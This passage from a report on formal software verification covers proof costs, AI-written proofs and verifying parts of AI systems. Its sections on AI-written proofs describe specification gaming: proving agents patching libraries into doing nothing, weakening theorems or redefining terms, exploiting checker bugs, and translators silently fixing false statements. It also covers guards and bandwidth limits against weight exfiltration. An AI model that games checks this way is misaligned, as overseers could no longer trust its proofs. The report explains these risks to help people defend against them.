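The trial does not show whether annotations are worth the effort on more critical code, because the loop was trivial and the engineers were imagining the same work across a whole codebase. They did want a tool to prove that a parser, the code that reads outside input, meets its specification, but Li and colleagues found no such tool.

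The experts most often answered that engineers lack training, while these engineers objected to how much the tools required of them. A company will pay for courses or look for easier tools depending on which explanation it accepts.

### Remedies that companies have tried

A company can reduce the cost of verification by reusing its specifications. AWS uses its specifications to check designs, monitor running systems, simulate heavy loads and judge test results. Brooker and Desai call the returns excellent but give no figures. A company with only one project has fewer chances to reuse a specification, but it can still reduce the cost by proving less, as the ShardStore team did.

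AWS turned to P, a more approachable alternative to TLA+, to lower the level of skill required. P's wide use there suggests that this at least partly worked. But Brooker and Desai still list the steep learning curve among the main barriers. Many of the experienced engineers AWS hires are unfamiliar even with simpler techniques, such as deterministic simulation. This technique runs a whole distributed system on a single thread and controls the timing of every message, so that engineers can replay a failure exactly.

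Proofs that rely on SMT solvers can fail after small changes to the code, a problem that training cannot remove. For example, if a list is sorted, then a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every position i. The solver cannot try every i, so it uses heuristics to pick values, and these depend partly on how the formula is written. Renaming a variable can change which values it picks, and a proof that used to succeed may then run out of time. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, this instability hindered the adoption of Dafny at AWS. It also delayed releases of a verified program that controls who may access what. AWS has published advice on writing more stable Dafny code. Eight of the 29 interviewees said that giving the solver fewer facts at a time helps, but people then have to choose the facts, which makes the process less automated.

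Changing how verification fits into developers' work can greatly improve adoption. After Facebook moved Infer's reports into code review, the share of faults that developers fixed rose from almost none to over 70%. A poor fit can also keep a good proof from being used. One interviewee in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* described engineering teams that said "No human would write this" when they objected to code a verification tool had generated.

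Weak incentives are harder for one company to change. Some of the experts Garavel and colleagues questioned want regulators to demand formal methods, and one complained that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, regulators were a minor motive, well behind personal interest, probably because safety standards recommend formal methods without requiring them. Pressure from customers has worked better, at least in railways. After RATP asked for B on Paris line 14, Siemens later adapted the product for many other metros.

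### The case for proving less

In 1996, Jackson and Wing argued in *Lightweight formal methods* that most projects should not attempt full proof. They thought the only unique benefit of formal methods was that a machine could analyse the description of a system. But a proof usually cost about ten times as much as a specification, and even the specification often exceeded a project's budget. They therefore advised engineers to specify only the riskiest parts, in a language simple enough for automatic analysis, and to look for errors instead of trying to prove that none exist. They made an exception for safety-critical work.

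Critics object that this reduces analysis to testing, because a clean result no longer proves that the system is correct. Jackson and Wing reply that the main problem with testing is that it misses bugs. A model checker that searches an enormous number of states finds bugs much more reliably than tests that sample a tiny fraction of them. AWS's later experience supports this, since TLC found a 35-step bug in DynamoDB's design that extensive testing had missed. Jackson and Wing concede that a large system needs many partial specifications, which engineers did not know how to combine well.

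The case for full proof is strongest where a rare error can do great harm. Suppose a program mishandles one input in a trillion. Fifty million random tests would have about a 0.005% chance of finding the fault. If users' inputs are also random, the fault would occur about once in 2,700 years in a web shop with a million requests a day, but about every 12 days in a database with a million transactions a second. An attacker who found the fault by reading the code could trigger it on the first attempt.

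A proof rules out a fault, however rare, if the specification forbids it, but Balancer's specification did not. A company that spends its whole budget on proving one component will also have no money left to check the others. It therefore makes more sense to choose a method for each component than to use one method for the whole product.

Counting the bugs each method finds does not settle the argument either. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* points out that the number a fuzzer finds depends on both how good the fuzzer is and how reliable the program already was.

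### A decision procedure

When the interviewees explained where verification is useful, 22 of 29 mentioned how critical the software is and 11 mentioned clear requirements. Smaller numbers mentioned size and stability. Adding the possibility of an attacker gives five steps:

1. **Ask whether anyone could profit from a fault.** If so, base the chance of failure on how hard the fault is to find, not on how often it would occur by accident.
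2. **Estimate the expected loss.** Multiply the cost of a failure by the chance that a fault escapes testing and does harm within a year. The 1,000-line component in the earlier budget costs about $160,000 a year to specify, prove and maintain. If the expected loss is far below the cost of a proof, rely on tests and static analysis and stop here.
3. **Try to write the specification.** If the engineers cannot agree on what the component must do, spend the money on clarifying the requirements or modelling the design before attempting a proof.
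4. **Measure the part that matters.** Past projects have fully proved programs of several thousand lines. If the component is much larger, look for a small core that can enforce the most important property by itself. If there isn't one, check the design or compare the code with a simpler reference model.
5. **Count past changes.** If the code changes often but its specification does not, choose a proof that a tool can usually rerun without help. If the specification keeps changing, use lightweight checks until it settles.

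A component that passes all five steps is a good candidate for full proof. The $160,000 figure is only a rough guide, and it is probably too high for a new project because AI has made proofs cheaper to write.

### A web shop, a database and a hypervisor

The answers below are assumptions about typical products.

| | Web shop | Database commit protocol | Hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone profit from a fault? | Yes, but the shop can cancel suspicious orders | Seldom directly | Yes, by stealing other customers' data |
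| Cost of a serious failure | About $50,000 in refunds and lost sales | Millions of dollars, if it corrupts many customers' data | Millions of dollars, if it exposes many customers' data |
| Specification | Changes with every promotion | Short and stable | Short and stable for isolation, long for devices |
| Size | 100,000 lines | A few hundred lines as a model | Large, but the part that isolates customers can be small |
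| Changes to the code | Daily | Occasional | Occasional in the isolation core |
| Choice | Tests and static analysis | Model checking for the design, and tests that compare the code with it | Full proof for the isolation core, and lighter checks elsewhere |

If the shop has a one-in-five chance of a $50,000 failure each year, its expected loss is $10,000 a year, far too little to justify a proof. It can instead write a few rules for random tests to check. It needs a rule that every quantity is at least 1, as well as a rule that the total is never negative. With only the rule about the total, a customer could order one coat at $100 and minus one pair of shoes at $60, then pay $40. The shop can leave card payments to a specialist company, which would have good reason to verify more.

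The database must make each transaction take effect on every machine involved or on none. In a common protocol, a coordinator asks each machine whether it is ready to commit. If all are ready, it orders them to commit. Suppose machine A is paying machine B. Both are ready, but the order reaches only B. If A stops waiting and cancels, B gains money that A never loses. A model checker would find this sequence quickly, because the model is small. It could also check faster versions of the protocol, as one did for Aurora.

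The database's code needs its own tests, especially of how it handles errors. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that incorrect handling of non-fatal errors led to 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they tested. Engineers can test error handling by injecting faults into a deterministic simulation. If the bugs likely to remain after testing would cost more than proving the code correct, the company should consider a proof.

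The hypervisor justifies full proof because its customers may be hostile and a single fault could expose many other customers. The proof should cover the core that keeps virtual machines apart, as AWS's proof does for part of Nitro. For the simulated devices, engineers can prove selected properties with a tool like Kani, as Firecracker's engineers do, and fuzz the code that reads messages from guests.

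Ordinary tests are enough for the hypervisor's management software only if the core remains secure when that software misbehaves. Eight interviewees described the difficulty of connecting verified code to unverified code, which may break the proof's assumptions. The core should therefore check every request it receives, and its proof should hold for any request. Engineers also need to test for timing leaks like Spectre, unless the proof's hardware model includes timing.

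## Using AI to write the proofs

Nearly all the costs given so far are for proofs that people wrote by hand. In *Prediction*, a December blog post, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper. He also expected it to increase demand for them, because a proof could replace human review of AI-written code.

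Kleppmann thought language models suited this work because the proof checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model can then try again. But an expert still had to guide the process. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the coding agent Claude Code as able to complete many complex steps alone, with a person acting as "project manager" for the whole proof.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

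Ten months after Kleppmann's post, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library so that a fuzzer can look for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

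1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. It adds checks that crash the program on errors such as reading past the end of an array, so that these errors can't pass silently.
2. A tool joins this program to mathematical models of RISC-V and of a Linux process. It then generates the theorem that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
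3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for Claude to prove.

The last step would make cheating easy, because a library patched to do nothing would never crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

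The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

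Proving theorems about the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The proofs also cover any runtime code, such as the Lean runtime in which lean-zip's tester found an overflow. But the theorems apply only to single-threaded programs, and few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 or ARM processors and load the standard Linux C library, glibc, when the program starts.

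*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder that is. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the optimised x86 version. Zellic and V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published their first proof about a complete x86 program at the end of October. The proof assumes the exact processor of one test machine, and its theorem still allows the program to crash while glibc starts up.

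A fuzz harness is also a narrow specification. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library function that reads the next part of a file. It should limit each read to the bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the file's total size as the limit. The harness opens the file, reads once and closes it, which is always safe, so the proof succeeds. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

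Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that treat the input as a list of calls and allow every legal sequence. They have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. These harnesses are harder to prove because the proof must cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious property to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the main implementation of Signal's encryption protocol. The proofs cover the handshake, in which two devices agree on a secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps changing the key during a conversation. They show, among other things, that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secret again after a theft.

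Symbolic proofs assume that only the right key can decrypt a message. Computational proofs are more realistic, because they assume an attacker with limited computing power and show that an attack has only a tiny chance of success, provided the underlying ciphers are sound. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Against an attacker with a future quantum computer, the handshake's secrecy has only a symbolic proof.

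The agents verified a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. They did not verify the whole library, and the proofs leave out key generation. If a faulty generator produced predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though the theorems would still hold.

According to the WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the agents found no new vulnerabilities. To check that a real bug would violate the theorems, the team reintroduced two old bugs in test versions, and the agents proved that each one did. Two bugs are a small sample, but anyone who commissions a proof from AI should ask for the same test.

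### What proofs now cost

The Signal work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line.

Other AI-written proofs are shorter but can still exceed a million lines. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel used in teaching. The theorems show that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it, but not that it keeps programs' data separate.

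| Proof | Size of the program | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, written by people | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 | 19 per line of code |
| xv6, written with AI agents | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 machine instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line of code, or 183 per instruction |
| Typical library program in Anthropic's project | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

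By the old ratio, xv6 would look about 13 times as hard to verify as seL4, but the ratio no longer measures human effort. seL4's engineers wrote about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year. If all nine people credited on the Signal paper had worked on it full-time for four weeks, their rate would have been over nine million lines per person-year, about 600 times that of seL4's engineers. The line count for the Signal proof is also uncertain. DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines".

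Calendar time and money are more useful measures. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, whose original proof took six person-years, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Claude Code proved one stage of another compiler with no human-written proof code. Both projects had a human proof to follow, and the saving may be smaller when there is less to copy. According to slides from Lean, a 39,000-line proof about a checker for the smart-contract language Move took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, though people still had to supply the new proof strategies.

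*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates the cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust code, compared with $316 per line for seL4, excluding its tools. Cryptographic code is a favourable case, as it was for proof maintenance. At $5 a line, the first proof of the 1,000-line component in the earlier budget would cost $5,000 instead of $250,000. If the specification still cost $63,000, its share of the initial cost would rise from 20% to 93%.

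So Kleppmann was right that AI would make verification cheaper, at least where the specification is clear. It is less certain that verification has become mainstream. Keles says it has in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), and Gavran points to a spike in Google searches for the subject in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). But the largest results come from two AI companies, and the engineers in the BAE Systems trial, published in 2026, rejected every tool that needed annotations.

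### Errors in models and specifications

AI can write specifications as quickly as proofs, but no checker can confirm that a specification is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus cite two benchmarks that measure how often AI writes the wrong specification.

SysMoBench tests how well AI models can describe real systems in TLA+. Across the leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for conformance to the systems' code. When asked to describe etcd, a database that uses a published algorithm called Raft, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

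In another case, a model had to describe how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader. The real code keeps only each server's latest vote, but the AI's version kept the old ones too. Suppose server 1 votes for A and then switches to B, while server 2 votes for A and server 3 for B. B wins two to one in the real system, but in the AI's version each candidate has two votes from the three servers, so both appear to have a majority. An engineer who relied on this description could waste days on a fault that the real system doesn't have, or prove something about an election process that it doesn't use.

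FaithformBench tests whether AI tools translate mathematics into Lean faithfully, even when the mathematics is wrong. A false statement should stay false in Lean, so that its proof fails. This study is the source of the earlier example in which a false step about 3ˣ = 5 became provable once a tool declared x to be a natural number.

Every specially trained translator in the study silently corrected some errors in this way, and those best at translating true statements did it most. Presumably their training rewarded them for producing true theorems. In software, a translator that does this could hide a bug by adding an assumption that no real input satisfies.

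Using a second AI as a reviewer catches only some mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that AI wrote for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some of the specifications left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

Models of the hardware need checking too. While verifying xv6, the team found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the model of the RISC-V processor. Many projects can share such a model, so it doesn't have to be checked again for every proof, whereas a specification usually belongs to one product.

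### Dividing the work between people and AI

In DeepMind's system, one agent writes the specification under human guidance, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, confirms it against the approved specification.

This separation matters because an agent rewarded for completing a proof can also succeed by weakening the theorem. Whoever runs the project should therefore keep the approved specification where the proving agents can't edit it, and compare the final theorem with it word for word. They should do the same with the definitions it uses, because an agent could weaken the theorem without changing its wording, for example by redefining "secret" so that everything counts as secret.

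AI also makes bugs in the checker a bigger concern. Monniaux and Boulmé worried little about bugs in Coq because people were unlikely to exploit one by accident. An agent that tries huge numbers of steps to get a proof accepted might well find one. Keles notes that people now raise this possibility when new Lean proofs appear, and that the tool comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker would be another easy precaution.

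People still have to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs, which are about three times as long as seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need six and a half weeks to read them once. Engineers can test the part that describes the processor against real hardware, but checking the security definitions takes someone who understands cryptography.

### Whether AI can write the specification too

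Kleppmann expected the hard part to become writing the specification, but didn't think this would hold verification back. Writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand, and AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He thought the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable.

Some of the 2026 results support him. Anthropic's project needed no new specifications, because developers had already written the fuzz harnesses. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format. Lim and colleagues had agents infer each library's usage rules from its code and documentation, but people then checked the resulting harnesses by hand.

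Sceptics reply that a checker can compare one formal statement with another, but what people want is not a formal statement. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define precisely what an engine or a database must do, but no formula describes a good seat or a good user interface. Specifications drawn from existing code can also copy its mistakes, as the Hifitime test did when it listed a wrong value as the expected answer.

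A person has to make the final judgement, as the sceptics say, but AI can make it easier. It could look for a useless program that satisfies the specification, or for an input on which two possible specifications require different outputs. An engineer might overlook a rounding rule in a page of formulas but can easily say whether the midpoint of 3 and 0 should be 1 or 2.

This works less well when nobody has thought of the relevant property. Balancer's specification had no rule about the value of a share, so comparing different versions of its two rules would not have revealed the problem. An AI that knew of earlier attacks might have suggested the missing rule, but someone who understood the exchange would still have had to decide whether it was right. Specifications will therefore probably take less work to write, though the reduction will be much smaller than it has been for proofs.

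## Deciding which parts of an AI system can be verified

A chatbot depends on chips, an operating system, a compiler and a library of numerical code, as well as its trained model. Engineers have verified products much like some of these parts, so earlier projects can help us judge which parts of an AI system are worth trying to verify.

### The argument from the record

The successful proofs of processors, metros, kernels and compilers had four conditions in common:

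1. Engineers could write down precisely what the product must do, as with IEEE 754 arithmetic.
2. The product was small, like seL4, or very regular, like Airbus's flight-control code.
3. Engineers could describe the surroundings well enough, whether that meant a processor's instructions or a train's brakes.
4. The specification changed slowly, even if the code did not, as with Amazon's AWS-LC.

This suggests that proof will work for the parts of an AI system that meet these conditions and fail for the rest. This inference is only a rough guide, because it rests on successes that people chose to publish, nearly all from when people wrote proofs by hand.

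The verified products were small and changed slowly because labour was expensive, and AI has already weakened both limits. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries would have been far too long for people to write. But making proofs easier to write does not supply a missing specification or correct a wrong model of the system's surroundings.

### What a trained network is like as a target

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The scores are a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens, and the weights stay fixed after training. Donaldson points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that this gives the model an unusually clean specification for such a large system.

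Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) nevertheless describes modern AI as nondeterministic. The nondeterminism arises mostly because programs usually pick the next token at random, favouring those with high scores. A proof can handle this randomness by covering every possible choice, as seL4's proof covers every possible program that might run on it.

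Tools can already prove facts about small networks. Take one with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0 and 2, and y is a steering command that must never exceed 1. Interval analysis bounds h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on y is 2, which raises a false alarm. Splitting the problem at x = 1 removes the alarm, because h₂ is 0 and y equals x when x is below 1, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1 when x is above 1.

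Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid checking most of them, but the growth is the same state explosion that limits Spin. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change the problem, because even a clever language model cannot shrink the state space of the system it analyses.

Larger networks also lack a requirement as clear as "y must never exceed 1". Many people want a chatbot to be harmless, but no formula over its outputs can express this. The reply "take two tablets" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, yet a formula over the output alone must accept that reply for both patients or reject it for both. Adding the patient to the formula would require a model of the patient, and of everyone else who might ask. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes a similar problem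 in ordinary software.

Unlike a small local change to seL4, a new release of a model usually changes the weights throughout the network, so a proof that depends on the weights may have to be redone from scratch. A proof about the code that runs the model can still hold, because the weights are input to that code.

| | Isolation kernel | Compiler and numerical code | Behaviour in the open world |
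|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Short and precise | Precise, once someone has chosen a rule for rounding | None for "harmless" |
| Size | About 10,000 lines for seL4 | Large, but with much repetition | Billions of weights |
| Surroundings | Processor, memory and devices | Mainly graphics chips | People, and whatever the outputs affect |
| Change | Slow | Fast for the code, slower for the function it computes | Weights change with each release |
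| Closest past case | seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine | CompCert and Intel's arithmetic | The 737 MAX and Balancer |

### The isolation kernel

seL4 could isolate an AI model much as it isolated partly unverified software in the HACMS helicopter. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026) describes a project that runs a minimal system for using a model inside seL4, on an ordinary processor. There are other verified foundations to build on. According to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), an earlier issue, the company BlueRock has released the specifications and proofs of its NOVA hypervisor.

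With such a kernel, engineers could prove that the model's program cannot access memory without permission and can communicate only through its assigned channels. They could add a small verified program that limits how much data leaves. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, replies to customers normally total 4 gigabytes a day, and the program blocks anything beyond 5 gigabytes a day. Sending out all the weights would then take at least 200 days whatever the model did, and engineers could prove this without understanding the model.

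The limit applies to the number of bytes, though, not to their value. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 50 days to steal them. A competitor might also train a similar model on ordinary replies without stealing any weights.

The hardware is a bigger problem. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which read and write memory directly, but seL4's proofs hold only if no device overwrites the kernel. Engineers would have to place a hardware barrier between the GPU and the kernel's memory, then trust the barrier and the code that sets it up. AI servers also have many processor cores, while seL4's completed proofs cover only one. Timing leaks would also remain. The newsletter's 2025 issue uses the term "world-spec gap" for such differences between what a specification covers and what can happen.

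Isolation also does not limit harm through permitted channels. If the model writes a malicious program and an engineer runs it on another machine, the program can cause harm even though the kernel enforced isolation correctly.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running models in data centres that have few features, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. The most critical components would use formal methods. These restrictions create the conditions under which past proofs succeeded, but also limit what the data centres can be used for. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and considers existing technology good enough to start building.

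### The compiler and the numerical code

Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, recently started Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the project. They aim to prove that a fast program refines the mathematical function that defines the next token's scores, much as seL4's C code refines its specification.

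A fast program differs from the plain function in several ways. Paged attention stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in small blocks scattered through memory. Prefix caching reuses the work already done on the beginning of a text. Continuous batching adds new requests to a group that the GPU is already processing. A proof must show that none of these techniques changes the result.

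But rounding makes it hard to define "the result", because fast programs often change the order of additions, and the order can change the sum. Suppose a chip adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. In that order, the sum is 1. If the chip adds the last two numbers first, it should get −99,999,999, but at this size the format can hold only multiples of 8. The chip therefore rounds to −100,000,000, and the final sum is 0.

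The specification must therefore either fix the order, which may slow the program down, or allow a small error. If it allows an error of 0.001 and the two best tokens score 2.0004 and 2.0000, either could score higher, and the rest of the reply could be completely different. The Balancer theft showed that attackers can sometimes turn a tiny permitted error into a large one.

The same optimisations can weaken isolation between customers. If the size of a group affects the order of additions, one customer's scores may depend on how many others are using the server, which a strict noninterference property would forbid. If customers share a prefix cache, an unusually fast reply may reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. The function for the next token does not include time, so a program could implement it exactly and still leak information through timing, as processors vulnerable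 to Spectre did.

Engineers could start with narrower proofs. Donaldson's earlier tool GPUVerify checked GPU programs only for data races, which are common because thousands of threads run at once. He and his colleagues limited its scope to keep it highly automatic. Engineers could also prove that individual numerical routines match their formulas, which has precedents in Intel's division software and AWS's encryption code. A proof of a complete, fast server is still Keystone's goal.

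Even that proof would have to assume that the GPU behaves as its formal model describes, and it would need a verified compiler or a check of the compiled code. It would show that the server computes the AI model's answers correctly, but not that those answers are harmless.

### Behaviour in the open world

The closest precedents for a model that gives advice or acts on people's behalf are the 737 MAX and Balancer, where the specification itself was inadequate.

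One approach is to prove properties of a simpler system around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to surround the learned part with simpler guards so that it needs less trust.

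Suppose a neural network controls a pump that adds at most 5 litres a minute to a 100-litre tank. Once a minute, a small monitor reads the level and, if it is above 90 litres, switches off the pump, which takes up to a minute to stop. After a reading of 90 or less, the level can reach at most 95 by the next reading. If that reading is above 90, the level can rise by at most 5 more before the pump stops. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the network does.

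The proof assumes that the sensor works, that the pump cannot exceed its rated speed and that the switch responds in time. If the sensor stuck at 50 litres, the proof would no longer apply. MCAS also failed because of one bad sensor. But engineers can test each assumption separately, and they could install a second sensor.

Guards also suit AI agents that act through a narrow interface. A company could prove that its payment system never pays more than $100 on an agent's request without a person's approval. An agent could still make a thousand payments of $99, so the specification also needs a daily limit.

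Guarding open-ended conversation is harder because the guard must recognise harm. This usually takes another learned model, which also lacks a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar problem with self-driving cars, whose guards may need machine learning to detect other vehicles. NIST, the US standards agency, says that a proof by its researcher Apostol Vassilev, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

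### Certifying learned components in aircraft

Aircraft regulators must decide what evidence to accept for components that engineers have trained instead of programmed. DO-178C's rules on structural coverage and on tracing code to requirements work poorly for a neural network. A few tests may run every line of the code that does the network's arithmetic, so full coverage provides very little evidence about whether the network has learned something unintended. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

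EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has developed an approach called learning assurance, in which developers provide evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's performance on new inputs. SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, have a joint working group on the same problem.

Cofer (2023) describes a project in which the aerospace company Collins worked with EASA on using formal methods to meet some of the objectives for learned components. One relevant property, stability, concerns whether small disturbances near the training examples can greatly change the output. Another, robustness, concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is supposed to work.

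The Collins project tried the methods on a system that estimates how much longer a part will last. A stability requirement might be that a 1% change in a vibration reading changes the estimate by no more than 20 hours. If the network is small enough, a tool can prove this for every reading in a chosen range. A network that always output "500 hours" would also meet this requirement, so the maker still needs test data to show that the estimates are accurate.

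The data therefore becomes part of the specification. Engineers might require enough examples from worn engines, hot climates and faulty sensors, but it is hard to define "enough". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists, among other research needs, better tools for specifying data requirements and for collecting data that meets them.

Formal evidence can still be part of the wider safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes it alongside expert judgement and other evidence. Its criteria for formal evidence are close to those of DO-333: sound proofs, qualified tools, traceable assumptions and a verified model that corresponds to the system as built.

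### What experts and funders give priority to

Security experts rate formal verification as important, but not as the top priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance, behind frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do, which ranked third. Verification was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared collection of security resources ranked first.

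The item they ranked covered only mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission. These actions are much easier to specify than harmlessness. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could benefit from this recommendation.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists about areas of AI reliability and security research, and scored each area by multiplying its importance by its tractability. Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither of the two groups put proof at the top, though their rankings are not directly comparable because they answered different questions.

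ARIA has made a larger bet on proof, though it has changed its plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a team that would develop specialised machine learning for this purpose.

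In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

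A second reason, according to his successor Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

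ARIA's programme now starts with software, where proof has the better record, and Ammann cites seL4's performance in HACMS as evidence that this can work. ARIA still plans to move on to energy, transport and other physical systems. Neither reason for the change implies that ARIA tried to prove AI safe in the open world and failed.

### Does AI make the record obsolete?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. They think the small size of past projects is a poor guide to what can be verified, because AI can do the work that made proof expensive. Omohundro expects AI to produce verified systems quickly and cheaply, including the hardware that AI runs on. Such hardware could strictly limit how much computing power an AI uses and control whether it can copy itself.

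*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) supports the point about labour. In it, a formal-methods specialist who worked alone with a fleet of AI agents reports that proof became essential to productivity, because the checker made such fast work usable. The author does not claim that other researchers would get the same result.

Ammann, however, expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and ARIA is funding tools that help people examine those specifications and assumptions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists.

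Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to specify safety in 2024. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against both. ARIA's version allows requirements about probability, such as

P(harm if the AI acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ 0.001.

This does not require perfect safety. But both probabilities come from the model of the world, so the bound may be useless if the model leaves out an important cause of harm. Someone must also define "harm" within the model.

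Andrew Dickson used this kind of objection in 2024 to argue that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. Proofs are about symbols, and he doubts anyone can model the world accurately enough for the proofs to apply to it.

Omohundro replies that proving something about a physical system does not require simulating it in full, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness k and there is no friction, the total energy E stays constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With k = 100 newtons per metre and E = 0.5 joules, that limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight keeps moving.

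The energy acts as a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. The ellipse that Astrée uses for digital filters is another example. ARIA hopes that AI can find certificates for systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand, such as power grids.

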